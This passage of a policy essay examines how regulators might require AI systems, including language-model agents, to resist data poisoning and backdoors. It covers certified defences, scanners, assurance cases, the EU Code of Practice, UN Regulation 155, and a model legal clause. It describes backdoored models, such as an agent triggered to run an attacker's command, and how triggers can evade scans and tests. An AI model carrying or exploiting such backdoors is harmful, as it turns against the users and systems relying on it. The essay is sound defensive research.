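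The method amplifies small errors. With *n* numbers in each input, the basic version guarantees a prediction within δ of the right one only if the original model is within δ/(20*n*) on most inputs. For an input of 100 numbers and a tolerance of 10 points, the original model must be accurate to within 0.005 points on most inputs. An improved version amplifies errors less if the noise in the true answers is harmless. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove results for polynomials, where the amplification is much larger, and for a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees.

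These proofs make no assumption about how the attacker built the model, which is what a property requirement needs, but they do make assumptions about the task. The defender can check that the model is accurate on average, but generally has to assume that the true answers follow one of these simple patterns. Nobody has shown that this holds for the suitability of job applicants, let alone for the next word in a sentence. If suitability were close to linear, the firm could probably have used a handwritten points system. Goldwasser and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and leave open whether the method would work on broader classes of real data.

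An older proposal is to add random noise to each input and average the model's answers. The 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors warns that this method works only if the defender knows roughly how much the attacker changes an input. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can make a larger change.

### Certified defences

Other researchers train models in ways that let them prove something about the result. A *certified defence* comes with a mathematical guarantee against every attack within a stated limit. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) introduced one that works against data poisoning and is simple enough to check by hand.

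1. A fixed formula assigns each training example to one of *k* groups. The assignment depends only on the example itself, so an attacker cannot move other examples around by adding new ones.
2. The developer trains *k* separate models, one on each group.
3. The models vote on each new input, and the answer with the most votes wins.

Adding a poisoned example changes only one group, so it can change at most one vote. Suppose the firm trains 50 models to decide whether an applicant gets an interview, and they vote 35 to 15 in favour. If an attacker switches nine votes, the result is still 26 to 24 in favour, so nine poisoned examples cannot change the answer, whatever they contain. Ten switched votes would produce a tie, and the answer would then depend on how the firm breaks ties.

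Removing an example also counts as one change. Altering an example counts as two, because it amounts to removing the old version and adding a new one, which may belong to a different group. A guarantee against nine changes therefore covers only four altered examples.

This guarantee fits the sorter's property requirement well because both compare each result with the one the firm would have got if the attacker had published nothing. The guarantee also covers backdoors, as *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes, provided the trigger would not have worked without poisoned training data. Levine and Feizi's method also protects against an attacker who rearranges the data before training, because the developer sorts each group and fixes the random numbers. It does not protect against someone who controls the training software.

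The firm could also send an application to a person whenever the models' vote was close. Each automatic decision would then have its own guarantee, even if the application contained a trigger that nobody had discovered. An inspector would need to check how the firm divided the data, trained the models and counted the votes, but would not need to guess the attack.

#### The cost in accuracy

The guarantee cannot exceed *k*/2 changes, so resisting 250 planted documents takes at least 500 models, and resisting 1,000 web pages takes at least 2,000. But with more models, each one learns from a smaller share of the data. Levine and Feizi measured the effect using three standard image datasets. The last column shows how many additions or removals the system could withstand while still guaranteeing the right answer for half the test images.

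| Images | Models | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 93.36% | 509 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 89.20% | 20 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 50 | 70.16% | 9 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 250 | 55.65% | 5 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 1,000 | 44.52% | None: the vote was right on fewer than half the images |

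The method works much better on digits than on photographs because a model can learn to read digits from very few examples. Every defence may be limited in this way. According to the *lethal dose conjecture*, the amount of poison a learner can withstand is roughly the size of the dataset divided by the number of examples needed to learn the task. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) explains that, if the conjecture is true, partition methods come within a constant factor of the best possible defence. A developer who needs nearly all the available text to train one good language model would then have little hope of a strong guarantee from any method.

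#### Why text is harder

Language models make the method difficult for other reasons too. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) points out that a language model chooses one token at a time, and each choice affects all the later ones. A guarantee for the tenth token is useless if an attacker can change the third. The models could vote on whole answers instead, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10^470 possible answers of 100 tokens. Fifty good models might each word their answer differently, so every answer would get one vote.

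Many of those differences would be harmless, so Ghitu and Wicker distinguish *stability* (an attacker cannot change the answer at all) from *validity* (an attacker cannot produce a particular harmful answer). They devised a way to calculate how many training examples an attacker would have to change before a chosen harmful token or phrase could win the vote.

The researchers tested the method on a small language model that chooses software tools for an agent. They divided 50,000 training examples into 500 groups and fine-tuned a copy of a 1-billion-parameter model on each. They calculated that, in the median test case, switching the agent to a different valid tool call would require changing at least 249 examples, or about 0.5% of the data. The copies' combined vote chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. However, on a single graphics processor,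 each answer took 150 seconds instead of 0.3. Running the models in parallel would save time but require far more hardware.

The guarantees for ordinary conversation were weaker. Ghitu and Wicker divided a set of human preferences into 20 groups and used it to train three models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. Against an attacker who could change nine examples, basic voting guaranteed the first token of only 10–46% of answers. Guarantees against a specific harmful reply lasted eight or nine tokens on average.

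Voting helped in practice even where the proof did not guarantee protection. When Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data with a published attack, the attack succeeded up to 48.9% of the time against single models but at most 5.73% against the vote. A regulator could count this as evidence that the defence is useful, but the result covers only one attack.

All these experiments started from a finished language model and protected only the later training. Hu and colleagues' backdoor entered during pretraining, so every copy of the model would have contained it, and the vote could have been unanimous. To certify pretraining the same way, a developer would have to pretrain hundreds of language models from scratch, each on a small fraction of the text.

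### Indirect evidence

Nobody can yet prove that a large language model resists every poisoning attack, so a regulator has to decide how much to rely on weaker evidence about how the developer built the model and about the model itself.

#### Records and proofs of training

Records of data origin, such as the web addresses and dates that ETSI's standard requires, can reduce the number of attackers an inspector must consider. If the records show that the firm trained its sorter only on documents from ten vetted suppliers, someone who can merely publish a web page has no obvious way to tamper with the training data. Records are especially valuable against subliminal learning, because the training data may look like harmless numbers and the name of the model that wrote it may be the only warning sign. But a record of a document's origin is not evidence that the document is safe, and a dishonest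 developer can leave entries out.

In principle, a dishonest developer could be required to give its client a cryptographic proof that it ran a specified training procedure on specified data. Checking the proof takes much less work than repeating the training. Goldwasser and colleagues explain that this is not enough, because a malicious company can follow the procedure exactly and tamper only with the random numbers. The client must therefore also supply those numbers or obtain proof that they are genuine. Several servers could generate them jointly, as long as at least one was honest.

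Such proofs also take the company considerably more computing than the training itself. They suit a client who knows exactly which procedure to run and only needs someone else's computers, but most firms buy a model because they lack that expertise. And a company that trained on poisoned web pages could provide a valid proof of having done so.

#### Assurance cases

An *assurance case* is a structured argument that a system has some property. It divides a broad claim into narrower ones until each has evidence to support it, and it can include counterclaims. *Towards Assuring EU AI Act Compliance and Adversarial Robustness of LLMs* (Bueno Momcilovic, Buesser and colleagues, 2024) proposes using assurance cases to show compliance with the AI Act. It identifies 23 duties in the Act that concern safety, cybersecurity or robustness, 15 of them for providers of high-risk systems. Where a duty uses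 a vague word such as "appropriate", a provider writing an assurance case has to state how it interprets the word and why.

Their example for Article 15(5) starts from experiments in which unusual combinations of characters made language models swear or reveal hidden instructions. An engineer might first block the characters that cause the most trouble, then adjust the filter after testing it on the particular model, and retrain the model if filtering is not enough. The assurance case records why each step should help and what could still go wrong.

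*Developing Assurance Cases for Adversarial Robustness and Regulatory Compliance in LLMs* (Bueno Momcilovic, Balta and colleagues, 2024) shows the limits of such an argument. It presents one case for models that write code and another for models that write ordinary text, with claims drawn from a review of common attack patterns. In the case for ordinary text, the top claim is that the system is robust, but the claims below it concern jailbreaks written by hand and prompts generated by software. The evidence includes filters that look for strange wording and filters that paraphrase suspicious inputs.

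The argument for a general property therefore depends on a list of known attacks. Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues accept this and expect some attacks to succeed, so they want developers to keep revising the argument. Further training would require new evidence. An inspector can use an assurance case to find the weak points in a developer's reasoning, which may be its main value, but even a well-organised case does not prove the claim at the top.

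#### Scanners

If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can scan them for backdoors. Many scanners use *trigger inversion*, which starts with a suspicious output and searches for an input that produces it. The scanner uses the weights to calculate which changes to the input make that output more likely, which is far more efficient than trying inputs at random.

Finding a working trigger is strong evidence of a backdoor, but a clean scan is harder to interpret. The trigger may be too complicated for the search, or the scanner may never have looked for the attacker's chosen output. In one of Kaneko's experiments, a defender using an existing inversion method needed more examples to reconstruct the trigger rule as the rule became more complex. A clean scan is therefore evidence only about the backdoors that the scanner can find, much as passing a test for named attacks is evidence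 only about those attacks.

Scanning takes little enough effort to be worth requiring anyway, at least for models with published weights. Existing checklists include few checks of the model itself. Of the seven robustness and safety checks that Buscemi and colleagues list, only one examines the model, and it tests whether the model's stated confidence matches its accuracy.

#### Reading the model's internals

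The most ambitious substitute would be to understand how a model works and confirm that it contains no hidden behaviour. This is the aim of *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside neural networks. If researchers could account for everything a network computes, an inspector would not need to guess triggers.

That now looks a long way off. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced in December that Anthropic's interpretability team would shift its focus from complete explanations of neural networks, which had proved difficult, to safety tools that could be useful within 18 months. The team has had more success in translating a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already runs some monitors based on these tools, but Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

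Neel Nanda's team had changed direction earlier. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, he described the team's move to what he called a more pragmatic vision, with tasks on current models that researchers can test empirically. Both changes are sensible for people who want safer models soon, but they mean that interpretability will probably give inspectors better detectors in the next few years, not proof that a model has no backdoor.

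### Why ordinary software is easier to prove

Proofs that cover every possible input are becoming common for ordinary software. In *formal verification*, an engineer states a property in a precise mathematical language and proves that a program always has it. This used to take a huge amount of work. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

AI has greatly reduced the work needed to prove that software has a given property. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem reported that Claude had written machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, sometimes after fixing bugs in them. One proof covers test programs built from a library for a type of computer chip. It shows that no input up to a certain size, including one chosen by an attacker, can make these programs crash from a memory error.

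Nobody has to trust the AI that writes such a proof. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that a language model can produce nonsense without doing harm, because a proof checker rejects every invalid proof and makes the model try again. The checker is a small program that people have verified separately, so an inspector can rely on it and needs to read only the statement of what the proof establishes.

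Doing the same for the sorter is hard mainly because nobody can write down precisely what it should do. "Never reads outside its own memory" is easier to define than "ranks applicants by suitability", and the firm trained a model because it could not write the ranking rule by hand. A narrower property, such as ignoring the name of an applicant's college, is easier to state, but someone would still have to prove that it holds for a model with billions of weights that no engineer wrote and nobody fully understands.

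Formal verification could still protect the software around the model. A developer might prove that its data loader delivers every example exactly once and in the intended order, which would stop some of the data-ordering attacks that Shumailov and colleagues described. It might also prove that its conversion program changes each weight by no more than a set amount. These proofs would rule out particular ways of attacking the pipeline, so the inspector would have fewer to check by weaker methods. They would not stop poisoned documents, because software that works correctly can still collect and deliver them.

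### New Zealand's leaky buildings

New Zealand's housing shows what can happen when a law states properties that nobody can reliably check. The Building Act of 1991 introduced a performance-based building code, which described how a finished building had to perform instead of telling builders which materials and methods to use. For example, roofs and outside walls had to keep out water that could cause damage. Builders could follow officially accepted designs, which counted as compliance, or propose their own.

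In the 1990s, many builders used plaster-like cladding with no drained gap behind it on houses whose roofs had little or no overhang. Water got in and could not get out. The timber frame was often untreated, so it rotted. The damage was hidden inside the walls, and many owners discovered it only years after an inspector had approved the house.

May (2003), in *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes*, uses these failures to argue that flexible rules need strong accountability. The code stated what a wall had to achieve, but inspectors had to judge from plans and site visits whether an unfamiliar design would achieve it for years to come. Some inspectors worked for local councils and others for private firms that competed for builders' business, so a private inspector who demanded more evidence than a competitor risked losing customers.

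This case resembles the regulation of AI in several ways. A poisoned model can work well for years, just as a leaky house can look sound, and the people harmed cannot see the defect in either case. Following the accepted designs gave builders a safer legal position, as following harmonised standards does for AI providers. The AI Act lets some providers of high-risk systems assess their own compliance, while others need an outside body. Providers that assess themselves have even less reason to look for expensive problems than New Zealand's private inspectors had.

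The detailed technical standards of the time were also a cause, along with the code's general wording. They allowed untreated timber in house frames, so a builder could follow specific instructions and still put up a frame that rotted quickly once it got wet. When a list of approved methods is wrong, everyone who follows it makes the same mistake.

The comparison also makes an AI system's compliance look easier to test than it is. A wall that stays dry in a realistic spray test will probably stay dry in similar weather, but an attacker can read about a test for backdoors and choose a trigger that the test does not cover.

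New Zealand kept its performance-based code but tightened the checks through a new Building Act in 2004, which introduced licences for builders and formal accreditation for the authorities that approve their work. This was reasonable because builders already knew how to keep water out of a wall, and a competent inspector could learn what to look for. An AI regulator could license developers and train inspectors in the same way, but there is not yet an equally dependable method for large language models that it could teach them.

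## Rules that combine a property with a list

Some regulators have combined a general property with a list of attacks in the same rule, because inspectors cannot yet reliably check such a property in a large model and drafters cannot list every attack. The list gives inspectors something to check, and the property covers attacks the list omits. How well this works depends on who may change the list, who may depart from it and who checks the result.

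### The EU Code of Practice

The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to reduce "systemic risk" and keep their models secure. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part, along with a statement by the independent experts who led the drafting.

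Under Commitment 6, each provider that signs the Code defines a "Security Goal" specifying the kinds of attackers its defences must stop. These must include insiders and "non-state external threats". The glossary defines such a threat as a group roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. The group has major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no existing access to the company.

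This describes a class of attackers well, because an attacker who invents a new technique still belongs to the class. The Code's definition of insider threats also covers accidental leaks and AI models that act against the company, both of which fall outside the general sentence of Article 15(5).

Appendix 4 of the Code lists 25 security objectives, each with measures for achieving it. To prevent unauthorised network access, for example, a provider uses multi-factor authentication, strong passwords and other measures, including one named technical protocol. A provider may replace any listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, but it must justify the change in a report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The list names defences rather than attacks, and each objective states a narrow property that must hold.

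Commitment 6 is mainly about theft. Its stated purpose is to control the risks from unauthorised release, unauthorised access and stolen models, and planting poisoned web pages involves none of these. Only one of the 25 objectives mentions tampering with training data. Its aim is to reduce the risk of sabotage by having providers check the data for signs of tampering. It appears under the heading "Insider threats", so a provider could argue that it has to look only for changes made by its own staff. Commitment 5, on safety, mentions filtering training data, but only as an example of what a provider might do.

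The Code also exempts a model from Commitment 6 if anyone can download a more capable one. This exemption makes sense for theft, since a thief could get the better model for free, but less sense for tampering, because a backdoored agent can damage its users' computers even when a more capable model is available.

Providers decide a great deal under this design. They define the Security Goal and, as CSET (2025) points out, the level of risk they consider acceptable, although they must do so before deciding whether to release a model. The AI Office can challenge their choices, and following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, according to the Code's objectives as reproduced in Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025). The office has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways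 for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

The list is slow to change, and a new entry binds only the companies that accept it. The European Commission plans to review the Code at least every two years and will invite signatories to sign each update. Signatories may also withdraw at any time. The list puts some pressure on companies that never signed, because the Commission expects them to explain their own measures, for instance by comparing them with the Code's. The experts who led the drafting had asked for updates that could take effect immediately in exceptional cases.

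A provider must update its report when an incident, a near miss or a new development seriously undermines its argument that the risks are acceptable. It must also update the report for its most capable models every six months, with a few exceptions. A new attack can therefore affect a provider's duties before anyone edits Appendix 4 of the Code, as long as the provider recognises that the attack matters.

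### UN Regulation 155

Car makers have worked with a mixed rule for longer. In countries that apply UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), a national authority must approve the cybersecurity of each type of vehicle. The manufacturer first needs a certificate, valid for up to three years, showing that it has a system for finding and managing security risks throughout a vehicle's life. It must then assess the risks to that vehicle type and protect against them.

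An annex lists threats and matching defences. Most of its entries name a family of threats and give a few examples. The entry on false messages, for instance, includes fake satellite-navigation signals and an attacker who simulates many nonexistent vehicles. The annex also covers abuse by staff and employees' failures to follow security procedures, so it is not limited to outside attackers.

The manufacturer must consider every threat in the annex "as well as any other relevant risk", and must use another defence if a listed one is irrelevant or insufficient. The Code of Practice allows providers to replace a listed measure, but it requires a better one only indirectly, because the measures together have to meet the provider's Security Goal.

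The list still makes enforcement easier. An authority must refuse approval if the manufacturer overlooked a listed threat or left an identified risk untreated. If the manufacturer overlooked an unlisted threat, the authority would have to show that it was relevant and that a proper assessment would have included it. Authorities also test vehicles, but only by sampling, and they concentrate on risks the manufacturer rated as high.

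National authorities have some freedom too. The Italian Type Approval Authority (2022), for example, adopted its own procedures and criteria for applying the regulation. To prevent large differences, each authority must share its criteria before its first approval and give the others 14 days to comment. A working group settles any remaining disagreement.

Even an uncontroversial change to the annex's wording can take eleven months. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2023) records an April 2023 proposal to improve the explanations and examples of false-message threats. All 35 parties present voted for it that June, and GlobalAutoRegs dates the resulting amendment to March 2024. The delay probably did little harm, because manufacturers already had to consider relevant threats that the annex did not mention.

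### Disclosure laws in three US states

California, New York and Illinois have chosen process requirements instead. Their laws apply to large developers of the most advanced models and rely mainly on publication and reporting.

*New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) compares three state AI laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must also publish frameworks, but they have only 72 hours to report an incident and face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster,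 it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

Each developer writes its own framework, so these laws can stay current if developers update their frameworks as research advances. An auditor can check whether a company kept its promises, which is easier than checking whether its models resist every attack. But if a company promises little about training data, its framework barely limits how it handles that data.

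| | Code of Practice | UN Regulation 155 | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the security goal? | The provider, who must include certain attackers | The countries that agreed the regulation | The developer, in its framework |
| Who writes the list? | Experts whom the Commission appointed | The same countries, by vote | The developer, if it wants one |
| When may a company depart from the list? | When an alternative achieves the same objective | When a listed defence is irrelevant or insufficient, and then it must | When it changes its own framework |
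| Who checks? | The AI Office | A national authority, before approval | State authorities and, in Illinois from 2028, independent auditors |

### Can incident reports show when to revise a list?

A regulator could use incident reports to decide when its list needs a new entry. The Code of Practice sets four deadlines for a first report, depending on the harm:

- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
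- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for other serious harm, such as harm to health, property or fundamental rights.

Each period starts when the provider learns that its model was involved. This is a problem for backdoors, because the victim may see only that a computer was hacked or a job application failed. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of successful attacks are traced to the model and reported. On average, the regulator would then receive its first report after about 50 successful attacks, and it would take about 150 to have a 95% chance of at least one report.

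The first report may not help much with revision either. It covers the harm and the chain of events, but the provider can leave the root cause analysis until the final report. That report must include the analysis and is due 60 days after the provider resolves the incident.

As enacted in 2025, California's law counts tampering with a model's weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. A developer that discovered a backdoor before anyone used it would generally not have to report it under that heading, even though a regulator might need to know about it.

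*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a report that the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic after their recent safety incidents. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU and how the companies had changed their practices. The last question is the most useful for revising a list, because if several companies adopted the same new defence, that would suggest the list should include it.

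UN Regulation 155 has a better model for this purpose. Manufacturers must report to the authority at least once a year on the results of their monitoring, including new attacks, and confirm that their defences still work, even if nobody has been hurt. For AI, a regulator should also look at published research, since all five attacks on training examined earlier came from researchers rather than incident reports. Incident reports would still help the regulator decide which attacks are urgent.

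### Principles first, rules later

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that regulators of the most advanced AI systems begin mostly with broad principles, such as "frontier AI systems are safe and secure", and add specific rules as good practice becomes clearer. A few specific rules could apply from the start, such as a requirement that developers report certain facts about a model.

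Schuett and colleagues want regulators and independent experts to supervise developers closely, and suggest that some regulators might work permanently in the developers' offices. Developers might have to submit a structured argument that a system is safe before releasing it. Governments would urgently need to hire experts to judge those arguments.

Schuett and colleagues base their case on the assumptions that the risks are changing and poorly understood, that many defences are immature, and that developers are in the best position to invent better ones. If a regulator prescribes a defence too early, companies have less reason to look for a better one. Schuett and colleagues apply this reasoning to training data. They would keep requirements for checking it fairly abstract for now, partly because standards bodies may lack both the expertise and access to the data.

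The research on poisoning supports the first two assumptions. Another assumption, that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules, is more doubtful. Judging is very hard with backdoors, because even an expert with full access to a large model cannot confirm that it has none. Regulators may also have too few staff. In their 2025 statement, the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter wanted 100 staff in the Commission's AI safety unit. They also complained that nobody there was assigned to follow developments at the frontier of AI.

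Schuett and colleagues also assume that developers can cope with uncertainty about what the law requires. That is reasonable for OpenAI or Google but not for the ten-person firm with the job-application sorter. They limit their proposal to developers of the most advanced systems and accept that more detailed rules might be better if their assumptions are wrong.

The EU has begun to add detail in one area. The Code requires providers to define who is responsible for managing risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published 15 months after the Code, offers a detailed checklist for doing so that draws on other safety-critical industries. Those industries have long experience with company organisation, so the checklist does not show that regulators could write an equally good one for poisoned data.

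### What industry objected to

Some companies wanted the Code to stay closer to principles. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, an unsigned two-page submission, called the draft's security measures "overly prescriptive", including those for protecting stored model weights. Microsoft's German subsidiary sent the document to the economics ministry in February 2025, according to Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2024), an entry in the German parliament's lobbying register.

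Microsoft asked for measures that were "risk-based and outcome-oriented", with technical standards supplying the detail where possible. By "outcome-oriented" it seems to have meant something close to a property requirement, since it wanted developers to choose their own methods. It also objected to a commitment to spend a fixed percentage of engineering hours on safety work, because it thought this would discourage companies from automating that work. The criticism is fair, because a rule about hours measures effort, and a company that found a faster way to test its models could end up in breach.

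The final Code keeps many specific security measures, including encryption of a stated strength, but lets providers replace them. BSA, a software industry trade association whose members include Microsoft, welcomed its "additional flexibility", according to Agence Europe's *BSA on Improvements to the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). But Bitkom (2025), the German digital industry association, complained on the day of publication that the testing duties were extensive yet vaguely worded. Industry therefore objected both to too much detail and to too little, and both complaints can be right about different parts of the Code.

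Companies have an interest in rules that leave them more choice. Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants* reports that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl accused large technology companies of trying to weaken the Code. The accusation is a reason to ask what the public loses when providers choose their own methods, though it doesn't show whether any particular measure was too prescriptive.

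One loss is the ability to compare providers' results. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that providers have considerable freedom in how they evaluate biological risks, and that their different methods, baselines and report formats make the results hard to compare. The same freedom in testing for poisoning would make those results just as hard to compare.

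### A model clause

The clause below illustrates how a legislature might combine the best features of these designs. It uses the Code's description of an outside attacker and UN Regulation 155's duty to look beyond the list.

1. **Property.** No group of ten skilled people with €1 million, six months and no inside access shall be able to make the system break its written specification on more than 1% of the inputs they choose, in up to 32 attempts at each input. The system shall also stay within this limit when nobody interferes.
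2. **Annex.** The provider shall test the system against every attack in Annex A, dated 1 September 2026, under the conditions stated there. Passing these tests does not establish compliance with paragraph 1.
3. **New attacks.** Within 30 days of learning of a relevant attack that Annex A does not cover, the provider shall assess whether it could work on the system, take reasonable steps to reduce the risk, and inform the authority.
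4. **Revision.** The authority shall decide within 60 days whether to amend Annex A whenever an independent laboratory reproduces a new attack or a provider reports that one has succeeded. It shall review the whole annex every 18 months. An amendment takes effect after 90 days unless Parliament objects.
5. **Evidence.** The provider shall keep its test results, records of where its training data came from, and its assessments under paragraph 3. For a component that it bought, it may rely on the supplier's evidence.

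A successful attack could prove a breach of paragraph 1, but no inspector could certify that a large model satisfies it. Routine inspections would therefore focus on paragraphs 2, 3 and 5. The second sentence of paragraph 1 covers accidents, such as unintended subliminal learning.

### The agentic backdoor under the clause

Suppose this clause had applied in October 2026, when Hu and colleagues published a backdoored agent that ran an attacker's command far more often than the 1% limit allows. Suppose also that Annex A already included data poisoning, but its test used rare triggers on models straight after pretraining.

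Because the attack was an experiment, no incident report would have arrived. Providers' security teams and somebody at the authority would have had to read the paper. If neither did, the clause would have failed at the first step, noticing the attack. An authority could reduce this risk by paying a few people to follow the research and send every provider a short notice about each important attack. The notice would also start the 30 days in paragraph 3.

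The property probably already covers the attack, because the attacker needs no access to the developer's computers and running a stranger's script would break any sensible specification. In Hu and colleagues' smaller experiment, 2,500 documents made up 0.0005% of the training text, so the 0.1% in their main experiment corresponds to roughly 500,000 documents. An attacker with €1 million could spend €2 on each. Software can write a page for much less, although getting so many pages past a developer's filters might be expensive. If paragraph 1 had limited the attacker to 1,000 pages, as the sorter's rule does, the main experiment would not have shown a breach.

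Meanwhile, developers would have 30 days to assess their own agents. They could not retrain a large model in that time, but they could search their data for documents that connect ordinary file paths with download commands. They could also stop the agent from running downloaded scripts without the user's approval. This would block the command in the experiment whatever the trigger was, but not a backdoor that did something else, such as deleting files. Paragraph 3 would require such steps before anybody had amended the annex.

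An independent laboratory would have to reproduce the result to trigger the revision. Training a model with 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens takes about 2.4 × 10^21 operations, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. A processor that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second would need about 1,700 hours. A laboratory with a few dozen processors could do the pretraining in days, and a national institute could easily afford it.

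Only the test conditions in Annex A of the law would change, and Paragraph 1 would stay the same. The test would use ordinary file paths as well as rare strings, place the poison in ordinary prose, and examine the agent after fine-tuning.

If the laboratory took two months, the authority used its full 60 days and Parliament did not object, the new test would apply in about May 2027, seven months after the paper. That is much faster than for prompt injection, which appeared in the draft European standard three years and eight months after it was named. But seven months is still slow when an attacker can copy a published method in a week, so the clause depends heavily on the temporary measures in paragraph 3.

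### Objections to the clause

#### The annex becomes the ceiling

Providers may run only the tests in Annex A, because those are the tests inspectors know how to run. The last sentence of paragraph 2 removes a legal excuse for doing this but not the incentive. UN Regulation 155 has the same weakness.

An authority could make paragraph 3 as easy to enforce as the annex. It could pick three attacks published in the past year that are not in Annex A and check whether the provider has a dated assessment of each. The provider's assessments might be poor, but the authority could compare them with those of other providers. In the EU, the legislature would also have to ensure that following a harmonised standard created a presumption of conformity only with paragraph 2. Otherwise the standard would again make the annex the most a provider had to address.

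#### Revision escapes parliamentary control

Every new entry costs companies money, so officials who can add entries have power over those companies. Article 7 of the AI Act already sets up a similar arrangement. The Commission can add uses to the list of high-risk systems, and the Parliament or the Council can block the change within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months.

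Busy legislators may rarely use such a veto, particularly on a technical annex. The most important choices are which attackers a system must resist and how often it may fail, so the clause keeps these in paragraph 1, where only the legislature can change them. The authority chooses the tests. Elaborate tests could still make compliance much more expensive, so the authority should have to publish a cost estimate with each amendment.

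#### Small firms cannot follow

The firm with the job-application sorter cannot imitate a team with €1 million or read every new paper on poisoning. The Code of Practice makes some allowances for small companies, such as less detailed reports and possible support from the AI Office. But few small companies train models advanced enough for the Code to apply, while many build high-risk systems on models they have bought.

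Paragraph 5 helps those firms, because the company that trained the language model would supply the evidence about pretraining. The sorter firm would still be responsible for the job applications and other data it used for fine-tuning. For that data, the authority could provide a test kit along with its notices of new attacks, so the firm would only have to run the tests and keep the results.

Even with this help, the firm could not show that it met paragraph 1. A legislature could reasonably apply that paragraph in full only to companies that train large models. It could treat a small firm as compliant if the firm completed the tests, responded to the notices and used a supplier that accepted the full duty. This would leave a gap, because an attacker could poison the small firm's own data with a method too new to appear in a notice. Closing the gap would mean requiring a ten-person firm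 to defend against attacks that the largest laboratories cannot yet rule out.
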